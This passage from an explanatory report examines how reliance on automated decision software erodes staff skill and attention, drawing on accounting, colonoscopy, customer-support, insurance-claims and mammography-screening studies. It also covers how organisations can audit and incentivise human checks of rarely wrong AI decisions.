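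Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why AccComp's balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, a task FAMSyst had always done automatically. Amy said "we kind of didn't even know" that the software did this or that someone needed to. AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's vendor, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. One accountant believed the firm would have faced sanctions without their help.

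Greater care alone would not have prevented this. A careful accountant can recheck every figure on a form, but she will not notice a missing entry unless she knows it should be there.

When the key user left, John, the team leader, began to understand how much skill the team had lost. He knew fixed asset accounting well and had managed the introduction of FAMSyst, yet he had not seen the loss coming. He said all had seemed well as long as the program was running. Carol, who ran the department, found out when she asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report. The claims handler in the earlier example could explain little more when she passed on the software's score to a policyholder. Some people at AccComp had raised the possibility of losing skills while FAMSyst was in use, but nobody acted on it. Clients and the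 tax office eventually exposed the errors, much as outsiders did at TD Bank.

The accountants regained their skills slowly. They opened old client files in an offline version of FAMSyst and tried to work out how it had reached its figures. They studied its manual and the tax rules and asked colleagues in other departments for help. AccComp ran workshops on example cases, sent staff on Chamber of Commerce courses and made attendance compulsory. It also had staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and the firm had begun to automate some of the repetitive work again.

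The firm's accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard, according to *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024). He may be right about the benefit, since the software saved a great deal of time over seven years and nobody has compared that saving with the harm the disruption caused. Forgetting a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. But AccComp's accountants remained legally responsible for clients' records that they could not explain, even in years when every figure was correct.

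### How reliance, attention and skill affect one another

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with system dynamics, a method for tracing how causes feed back on one another. They start from a pattern called "shifting the burden", in which people relieve a symptom with a quick remedy and neglect a slower one that would address the cause. One of their examples is drinking coffee to cope with tiredness instead of sleeping properly. At AccComp the symptom was the amount of work fixed asset accounting took, and there were two ways to reduce it.

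| Loop | How it works | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Difficult work demands attention; attention builds skill; skill makes the work easier | Balancing |
| Reliance | Difficult work leads people to use software; the software makes the work easier | Balancing |
| Individual skill loss | Reliance makes people complacent; they pay less attention and lose skill; the work becomes harder to do unaided, so they rely on the software more | Reinforcing |
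| Organisational skill loss | Reliance improves the firm's results; managers become complacent and stop enforcing training; staff pay less attention and lose skill; reliance grows | Reinforcing |

A balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does, while a reinforcing loop amplifies it. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of links where more of one thing leads to less of the next, and reinforcing if it has an even number. The individual loop is reinforcing because it has two such links. Complacency reduces attention, and skill reduces the difficulty of the work.

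Accountants come to rely on software instead of building their own skill partly because software makes the job easier on the day they start using it, while becoming skilled takes months or years of attentive work. The loss of skill also stays hidden until someone has to do the work without the software, and at AccComp nobody had to until 2015.

This got worse because managers saw faster work and no complaints, so they had no obvious business reason to pay for training in a task the software was handling. A regulator or professional body could give them one by requiring staff to stay competent. The researchers suggest that such pressure might protect skills in hospitals, for example.

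The accountants relied on FAMSyst more heavily because it rarely failed, coped with complicated cases and could explain its results. The vendor had designed the explanations to keep users informed, but having them available seems to have reassured the accountants enough that they didn't read them. A rule requiring AI systems to explain their decisions could fail in the same way if nobody has to use the explanations.

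The researchers recommend that managers focus on attention, which is easier to observe than skill. A manager can see whether staff follow the calculations, keep up with the rules and check the results. AccComp could, for instance, have had each accountant prepare one client's report by hand every year before seeing FAMSyst's version. This would have taken a few days of work, and comparing the two reports would have tested both the accountant and the software.

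The loops are an explanation that fits one firm, and the researchers built them from the same interviews the loops explain. Professional accountants later reviewed the model and found it useful, but that is a much weaker test than predicting what happens elsewhere. The model also does not show how quickly people lose a skill.

### Why ordinary cases prepare people for unusual ones

Bainbridge had warned that people lose skills they do not use. Office staff who handle routine cases keep their skills in practice and also learn what a normal case looks like. A claims handler who has seen a thousand ordinary roof claims knows roughly what a builder charges for twenty slates and what storm damage looks like in a photograph, so she notices when an estimate is odd.

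If a new claims handler sees only the exception queue, her sense of what is normal will shift. Suppose 1% of all claims are fraudulent but 20% of those in the queue are. She may come to think one claimant in five is dishonest. If asked to audit routine claims, she would probably raise many false alarms.

Routine work also provides frequent feedback. A junior who decides twenty simple claims a day soon hears about her mistakes from a supervisor or an annoyed policyholder, and can try again the next day. A difficult injury claim may take two years to settle, and by then she may have forgotten why she valued it as she did.

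Beginners can safely learn on simple cases because mistakes there do little harm, but insurers are now automating many of these cases. *The Adjuster's Year Ahead* (Hashish, 2026) describes AI taking over intake, summaries and the review of minor claims, while adjusters (the American term for claims handlers) interpret its analyses and defend their own judgement in serious injury cases. Experienced adjusters may welcome the change, but beginners would have to start with serious injury cases.

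Staff do not need to decide all 95,000 of the insurer's routine claims to learn from them. A few hundred well-chosen claims, with prompt feedback, might teach a junior more than thousands of repetitive ones. But someone has to set those claims aside and pay for the time, whereas before automation staff learned through their ordinary work at no extra cost.

### Knowledge that belongs to the firm

An accountant who can calculate depreciation takes that skill with her if she changes jobs. A firm also depends on its staff's knowledge of the firm itself, such as why a rule exists, which workaround deals with a known fault, and whom to ring about a difficult client. Much of this is never written down, and a newly hired expert will not have it.

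Suppose the home insurer escalates every roof claim made within 60 days of a policy starting. A former manager introduced the rule after a gang of fraudulent roofers targeted the company. Twelve years later, the rule still works as written, but nobody remembers the gang, so staff can't tell whether the rule is still needed or whether to extend it to a new scam that looks similar.

AccComp lost both kinds of knowledge. Its accountants could relearn the tax rules in courses, but they had to search old files to find out how particular clients' assets were treated, and they had to pay the vendor for help with the missing depreciation. By then the vendor understood part of AccComp's work better than AccComp did. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that such dependence gives a supplier more bargaining power.

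In Michigan, employees who knew how late filing had normally been treated were able to tell their director that MiDAS was getting it wrong. Auditors of Meta's automated product reviews need similar experience to spot risks that a questionnaire leaves out.

A company can sometimes reverse course before it loses this knowledge. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It withdrew the cuts within weeks, while the staff still knew the work, and admitted that the roles had not been redundant. A company that waits two years can refill the posts, but many of the people who knew its customers and systems will have gone elsewhere.

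### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A hospital can measure skill more directly than an accounting firm can, by switching the software off and counting what doctors find. During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and researchers usually judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

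Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

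This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. The association persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods.

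Three months also seems too short for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. If AI did cause the decline, they may have become used to waiting for its marker and searched less carefully when the AI was off. That would be a loss of attention, which they might recover much faster than AccComp's accountants recovered their knowledge of tax rules.

A Norwegian trial found no clear decline in polyp detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was withdrawn. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

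| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards was still higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, which makes the group's result less certain. Among experienced doctors, the result is consistent with anything from a rise of about two percentage points to a fall of about five, so it does not rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one.

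Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the disagreement. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, also calls that study's result reassuring. On present evidence, using AI may sometimes make doctors less effective when they work without it, but the Polish figures alone do not establish that it usually does.

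### Customer support during outages

Evidence from customer support suggests that some AI tools teach their users. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a business software company. The company gave agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats with customers. Agents got it at different times, so the economists could compare those with and without it. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including what the most successful agents did differently.

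Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The assistant occasionally stopped working, and the economists studied how agents worked without it. Agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it. The improvement was larger for agents who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions closely. If they had only been relying on the assistant, they should have slowed to their old pace or below it.

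A support agent still dealt with every customer. She read a suggestion, decided whether to use it and saw how the customer responded, so she had dozens of chances a day to learn what worked. FAMSyst gave AccComp's accountants a finished form and nearly eliminated the tax office's questions. This difference probably matters. An exception queue is more like FAMSyst, because staff no longer see the routine cases at all.

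That explanation does not fit the Polish doctors, who carried out every examination themselves and apparently got worse anyway. The outages in the support study were also brief, and handling a chat quickly is different from solving a rare problem. The study shows that people can learn from AI while they keep doing the work, but it does not test what happens to them after seven years of not doing it.

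### What claims adjusters report

Claims adjusters are among the workers most critical of AI. Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, analysed comments about AI posted between June 2025 and May 2026. Claims Journal (2026) reports that 98% of adjusters' comments were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs.

These percentages are weak evidence about the software. People choose whether to post a review, as Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) notes, and an adjuster whose tool works well may not mention it. Glassdoor classified comments by whether they appeared under a job's "pros" or "cons", so a comment under "cons" shows that the reviewer disliked something about AI, not that the AI made mistakes. Fear of losing a job also affects the tone of reviews. A quarter of workers who listed AI as a drawback mentioned layoffs in the same review, according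 to HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*, and the number of adjusters employed in the United States fell by 21% in the year to May 2026.

Individual accounts are more informative because they describe how things go wrong. *You Know Who Really Hates AI?* (Taylor, 2026) tells the story of Ahmad Jackson, who worked for a large insurer that began using AI to take the first report of a claim. The AI was meant to handle simple claims and pass complicated ones to people. Jackson said that he and his colleagues instead received a flood of misclassified claims, which they had to redirect to the right department. The AI's summaries also contained invented details. When he unknowingly repeated these to claimants or their lawyers, they blamed him.

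This resembles, on a small scale, what Elish meant by a moral crumple zone. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster who now advises insurers, told Taylor that customers often do not realise AI is behind a mistake and assume the adjuster made it. Jackson still found AI helpful for small tasks such as extending a car rental. In his story, adjusters also made up for a poor routing rule because they knew where a misdirected claim belonged. Someone who had only worked with the new system might not have known that.

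Fewer people now have the chance to learn. Advertisements for entry-level adjuster jobs have fallen by almost 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for entry-level jobs generally, while demand for senior adjusters has grown. Glassdoor's report suggests that experienced adjusters are using AI to do the work juniors used to do, though these figures alone don't show how much of the decline is due to AI rather than other causes. Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* warns that insurers could eventually have too few experienced adjusters for complex losses and sudden catastrophes. An insurer that stopped hiring juniors in 2024 would not notice a shortage yet, because the people it trained earlier can still handle the difficult claims.

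## Breast screening in Sweden: a trial that counted the missed cases

Michigan could have tested MiDAS before relying on it by randomly assigning half of the fraud cases to the software and half to staff, then checking both. Swedish researchers ran a similar trial in breast screening. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software decided how many radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, would read each mammogram. The researchers then tracked for two years which women developed cancers that screening had not found.

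### How the trial divided the work

In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, although almost all are normal. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women joined the trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Their screening invitations told them about the study, and they could opt out.

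A computer assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken her images, so nobody could steer difficult cases towards one group. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI program called Transpara scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

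The researchers had planned a safety check once 80,000 women had enrolled. To pass, the AI group needed a detection rate above 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and its rate was 6.1. Radiologists made 46,345 readings for the 39,996 women in that group, compared with 83,231 for the 40,024 women in the control group. That is 44% fewer readings, though not necessarily 44% less time, because a suspicious mammogram may take longer to read than a normal one.

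### What the trial found

The detection rates below come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the other figures from Gommers and colleagues.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

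Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening caught. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. Specificity was no lower in the AI group than in the control group, so the AI group had no more false alarms.

Roughly two thirds of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer cancers appearing afterwards. Some of the additional cancers found at screening may have been growing too slowly to cause harm for years, if ever, so the rate of cancers between screenings is a stricter test. That rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

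The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading, which would be enough to justify it if it saved a lot of work. For this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, they had to decide in advance how much worse would be tolerable, and they chose 20%. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces the rate of these cancers.

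The control group's rate implies that double reading leaves 176 such cancers for every 100,000 women screened. At that rate, the results are consistent with anything from 62 fewer cancers to 32 more, and the margin would have allowed up to 35 more. Whether nearly halving the number of readings would justify 35 more cancers is a value judgment that the test cannot settle. If a hospital later replaced this system with a newer one that it had compared only with this one, the two 20% margins could together permit a 44% increase over double reading.

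### Cancers between screenings as a measure of unseen errors

An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening and before the next one. MASAI also included cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. An interval cancer may reveal an error in a case that everyone had passed as normal. It is usually found because the woman develops symptoms, even if she never suspects a mistake.

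Not every interval cancer is an error, because some tumours are invisible or absent at the time of the scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%).

Random assignment should give both groups in a trial similar numbers of these unavoidable cancers, so they do not bias the comparison. But they make the 20% margin more generous than it looks. If the Swiss share applied in Sweden, only about 55 of the 176 interval cancers would be avoidable, and the 35 extra cancers the margin allows would increase the avoidable cancers by nearly two thirds.

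Counting interval cancers can also change how well the software appears to perform. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested an AI system on Norwegian mammograms from 2004 to 2021. The 70% that the system rated least suspicious contained only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but 34.5% of the interval cancers. Radiologists had also cleared the mammograms of the women with interval cancers, so a hospital that compared the software only with radiologists' findings would conclude that it could safely ignore 70% of mammograms. This is the same problem as training a fraud score only on claims that investigators chose to examine.

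Software updates can mislead in the same way. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that people had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which people had missed at screening, the share hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%.

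### A radiologist still read every mammogram

For anyone who wants to automate routine decisions, MASAI's main limitation is that a person still read every mammogram. Even those with a score of 1 had one reader, who could catch an obvious tumour that the software had overlooked. The trial supports giving low-risk cases less attention, but not giving them none, as TD Bank did with 92% of its transactions.

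The trial used AI both to allocate readers and to help them find cancers, so the results do not show how much each use contributed. A low score might have made a lone radiologist less careful, especially since people tend to miss things they rarely see, but any cancers missed for that reason should be among the interval cancers. Unlike the colonoscopy studies, MASAI did not test how well doctors would perform if they lost the AI, though its radiologists did continue to see plenty of normal mammograms.

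### Clearing scans without a reader

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, came closer to removing the human reader. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compares two strategies in the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram as usual. In the other, cases that Transpara rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

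The AI strategy required 63.6% fewer readings and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3. It also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests and failed the non-inferiority test on that measure. The extra recalls must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI, because the strategy recalled nobody whose mammogram the software had cleared.

ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and the usual strategy missed 54. Those counts imply that the AI strategy found 43 more cancers, but the detection rates imply a gain of only about 31. The counts may leave out some cancers that radiologists missed when reading with AI.

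In Córdoba, two radiologists also read each woman's mammogram in the usual way, so no woman depended on the software alone. This protected the women and revealed many of the software's mistakes. But a cancer that both strategies missed would not affect either detection rate, and would appear only later as an interval cancer.

Chest X-rays provide similar evidence. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial, in which the software's answers did not affect patients' care, at five hospital sites in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts reviewed cases where the software and the radiologists' reports disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

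The researchers give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 X-rays. A hospital deciding whether to leave X-rays labelled normal unread should divide by the 12,422 with that label instead, which gives 0.25%, or one in 400. This rate still excludes anything both the software and the radiologist missed, because the experts reviewed only cases where the two disagreed.

The evidence for leaving the lowest-risk scans unread is therefore encouraging, but radiologists still read the scans in both studies. Results from one group of hospitals also may not transfer to another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset its threshold.

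### Who is liable for a missed cancer

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) reports that most legal experts consider the radiologist responsible for the final decision when a scan is read with AI support. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of wrongdoing, has warned that British doctors could become a "liability sink" for the software's mistakes, according to Patient Safety Learning. A liability sink is the legal counterpart of Elish's moral crumple zone.

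If no radiologist reads the scan, the patient has no radiologist to sue. Iong expects claims against the manufacturer, for a defective product, or against the hospital, which may be unable to delegate its duty of care to a machine. Revised EU product liability rules that cover software and AI apply from 9 December 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *How new EU product liability rules will impact the healthcare sector*. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier for patients to prove that AI had harmed them. The law firm Marks & Clerk notes that the UK does not yet have a body of case law applying negligence to medical AI.

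The manufacturer, ScreenPoint, could also defend itself by pointing to its regulatory approvals in the United States and Europe. These cover Transpara as an aid for doctors, and the company states that they do not cover clearing scans without one. A hospital that used the program that way would probably find it harder to pass the cost of a missed cancer on to the company.

Swedish patients can also seek compensation from Löf, an insurer that automatically covers patients in publicly funded care. Löf pays for avoidable injuries, including those from a wrong or delayed diagnosis, and patients do not have to prove negligence. Since it does not pay for unavoidable injuries, many women with interval cancers would probably receive nothing.

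Swedish law judges a diagnosis by what an experienced specialist would have done. In *Patientskadeersättning i den artificiella intelligensens tidsålder*, a law thesis from Lund University, Sitell (2025) argues that this standard needs revising now that software also analyses mammograms. A specialist can still examine the stored image years later and say whether the cancer was visible. It is much harder for a patient to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, so Sitell proposes letting courts order manufacturers to hand over their logs.

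### What banks, insurers and platforms could copy

Random assignment is the part of the trial that an insurer could adopt most easily. Once claims had arrived, a computer would randomly send half to the AI system and half to the existing process. The two groups would then differ only by chance, unlike Michigan's cases with and without staff, or YouTube's removals before and during the pandemic. Even large medical studies often lack this advantage. In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists chose when to use AI, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups.

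Some policyholders would object to an insurer choosing at random how to handle their claims. But an insurer that gives everyone the new system at once is also experimenting on them, without a comparison group. An insurer that ran a trial could set a safety limit in advance, as the MASAI researchers did, and stop if the AI group did badly.

The later check against the truth is harder to copy. A cancer exists whether or not a radiologist or a program recognised it, but whether a post is hateful depends partly on how someone reads the rule. Meta can have better-trained reviewers decide again, but they may still disagree. Whether money was laundered is a matter of fact, but often nobody ever finds out.

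Lenders are in a better position because they discover some bad approvals when borrowers stop paying. To learn about wrongful refusals, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. It would have to limit these loans to amounts the applicants could plausibly afford, and it would still lose money on some of them.

An insurer has no equivalent event to wait for, so experienced handlers would have to recheck a sample of decisions from each group without knowing which process had produced them. But they could do this within weeks, whereas MASAI's last participants joined in December 2022 and its main result appeared in January 2026. By then, a newer version of the software was available.

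Software can also help search the passed cases. In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers looked again if the AI disagreed with people's initial decision not to recall a woman. A bank could run a second, independently built model over payments that triggered no alert and have analysts investigate the ones it flags. That would catch some errors, but it could not show how many remained.

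The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies paid for MASAI. An insurer would have to pay for its own trial, and a bad result could help policyholders sue it, so few insurers are likely to run one unless a regulator requires it.

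## How to check decisions that are almost always right

Radiologists in the Swedish trial found cancer in fewer than one mammogram in 150. People who check software's decisions may work through even longer runs of cases with nothing wrong. As the software improves, each check takes as long as before but is less likely to find an error.

### The price of a careful check

As AI becomes more reliable, an organisation has to pay reviewers more to motivate them to check its decisions carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

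Suppose a reviewer values the time and effort of a careful check at *c*, the software is wrong with probability *p*, and a check catches a share *d* of the errors. If the organisation pays her a reward *R* for each error she catches, a check earns her *R* × *p* × *d* on average. She loses by checking unless this is at least *c*, so the reward must be at least *c*/(*pd*). If she values her time and effort at $2 per check and catches every error, the reward must be at least $40 when the software is wrong in 5% of cases and $2,000 when it is wrong in 0.1%.

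A $2,000 reward need not be expensive, because the organisation would pay it, on average, only once in every 1,000 checks. But someone has to confirm that each reported error is real, and a reviewer who checked 1,000 cases a month would have more than a one-in-three chance of earning no reward that month.

Paying for correct final decisions instead costs the organisation much more. A check corrects a wrong decision just as rarely, so the bonus must be just as large, but the organisation pays it on almost every case, including the 999 in 1,000 that the software got right by itself.

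| Software's error rate | Reward or bonus needed | Average cost per case, paying for errors caught | Average cost per case, paying for correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | $2 | $40 |
| 1% | $200 | $2 | $200 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2 | $2,000 |

Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with the accuracy of final decisions, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes may slow the growth, but the cost still rises without limit as errors become rarer. The proof covers random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with colleagues.

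Fines have the same problem. If the organisation discovers only a tenth of the errors that reviewers miss, it would need a $20,000 fine to match the effect of a $2,000 reward. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms may rationally respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

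The formula also shows when checking every case stops making sense. At an error rate of 0.1%, a $2 check pays for itself only if the average error does more than $2,000 of harm. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) makes a similar calculation in minutes. If an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but loses 600 if it gets through, checking stops saving time once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows the error rate checks less as the software improves. She gets faster, but in Lijo's model about 0.85% of her finished drafts still contain an error.

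These calculations depend on whose losses the organisation counts. Wrongful refusals often save an insurer money, so checking for them may never pay for itself if the insurer counts only its own losses.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people make less effort when software improves. He hired 181 recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, and marked their answers against the applicants' real test scores. Some recruiters received recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and others had no AI. He told those with an AI how accurate it was.

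Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI spent roughly 10 seconds longer, while those with the better AI spent no longer than those without AI. The effect on accuracy was much less clear. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) reports that recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a scale that also counted their confidence, but that difference was only borderline significant.

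Collins also points out that the better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had simply followed it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people put in less effort when they work with better software, but it gives little reason to buy worse software.

Even people who are trying hard tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal monetary rewards improved people's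 detection of rare targets, but rarity influenced their searching more than reward did.

Adding reviewers can cause more rare cases to be missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of those images, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more.

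Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 40% chance of spotting an error. The chance that at least two of them spot it is only 35%. The chance that at least one does is 78%, but an organisation that acts on any single objection will also have to deal with every reviewer's false alarms.

These experiments mostly involve quick judgements about pictures, and a claims handler who reads a file for half an hour may do better. But many of the experiments used targets that appeared in 10% of images or more. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport security. Good software can err at least as rarely.

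### When there are too many cases to review

Even motivated reviewers need enough time. Naito states the condition as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of cases, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the time available. The home insurer's 5,000 escalated claims take half an hour each, which uses all of its 2,500 hours. If the queue grows by 30% next year and the staff does not, each claim will get about 23 minutes. Even if the insurer doubles its staff, growth at that rate will use up the extra hours in 2.6 years.

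Naito cites research on patent examiners as evidence that reviewers under time pressure become more lenient. When promotions left examiners less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Naito's argument applies mainly to institutions such as patent offices and courts, which cannot control how many cases people send them. An insurer can shrink its queue by changing the threshold for escalation. Reviewers would again have half an hour for each remaining claim, but some wrong decisions would move to the routine stream, where nobody would look at them.

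### Audit samples and the rule of three

Reviewers who see only the exceptions cannot judge the routine decisions from experience. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a mathematical model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. Auditing a random sample of routine decisions provides the evidence these reviewers lack.

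Suppose staff recheck 3,000 random cases and find no errors. If the software's true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%, because at any higher rate the chance would be even smaller. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or 0.1% for 3,000 cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

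For 3,000 clean cases the bound is 0.1%. An organisation that makes a million decisions a year could therefore pass this audit and still make 1,000 errors. It would need 30,000 clean cases to bring the bound down to 100 errors.

The bound hardly depends on how many decisions the organisation makes, provided the sample is a small part of them. Large organisations can therefore check a smaller share of their decisions. One with ten million cases needs to check 3,000, whereas an insurer with 5,000 claims would have to recheck nearly half of them for the same assurance.

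Even if the audit finds errors, its estimate of the error rate has a wide margin. If the home insurer rechecked 500 of its 95,000 routine claims and found five wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 2.3%, or roughly 300 to 2,200 wrong claims. That would rule out an error rate of 5%, but it would not be enough to show that a new version of the software had reduced the rate from 1% to 0.8%.

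An audit describes the software and the cases as they were when staff drew the sample. After a major update, last year's clean results may be weak evidence about this year's decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes rules for US government agencies on when a change to an AI system is important enough to require a new legal process. It also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards. Such a rule would partly offset the fear that an audit will only create evidence for the other side, as the threshold tests did at Merrill.

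### Checking costly and rare cases more often

A simple random sample consists mostly of ordinary cases. If a tenth of the insurer's routine claims are large, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 100 of them. The insurer can instead check 500 large claims and 500 small ones, as long as it adjusts the overall result to reflect the true share of large claims.

| | Routine claims | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated errors |
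|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large claims | 9,500 | 500 | 20 (4%) | 380 |
| Small claims | 85,500 | 500 | 5 (1%) | 855 |
| All claims | 95,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,235 (1.3%) |

Staff found errors in 2.5% of the claims they checked, but large claims made up half of the sample and only a tenth of all routine claims. Weighting each group by its share of routine claims gives an error rate of 1.3%, so a manager who reported 2.5% would make the rate look nearly twice as high.

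The same method works for rare groups, such as posts in a language with few speakers or claims from people who cannot use the online form. A random sample of 1,000 might include only two such cases. Banks use a version called below-threshold testing, which concentrates on cases that just missed being escalated. But every group needs some checks, including the one that looks safest, or the organisation will have no estimate for it.

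### Deciding again without seeing the answer

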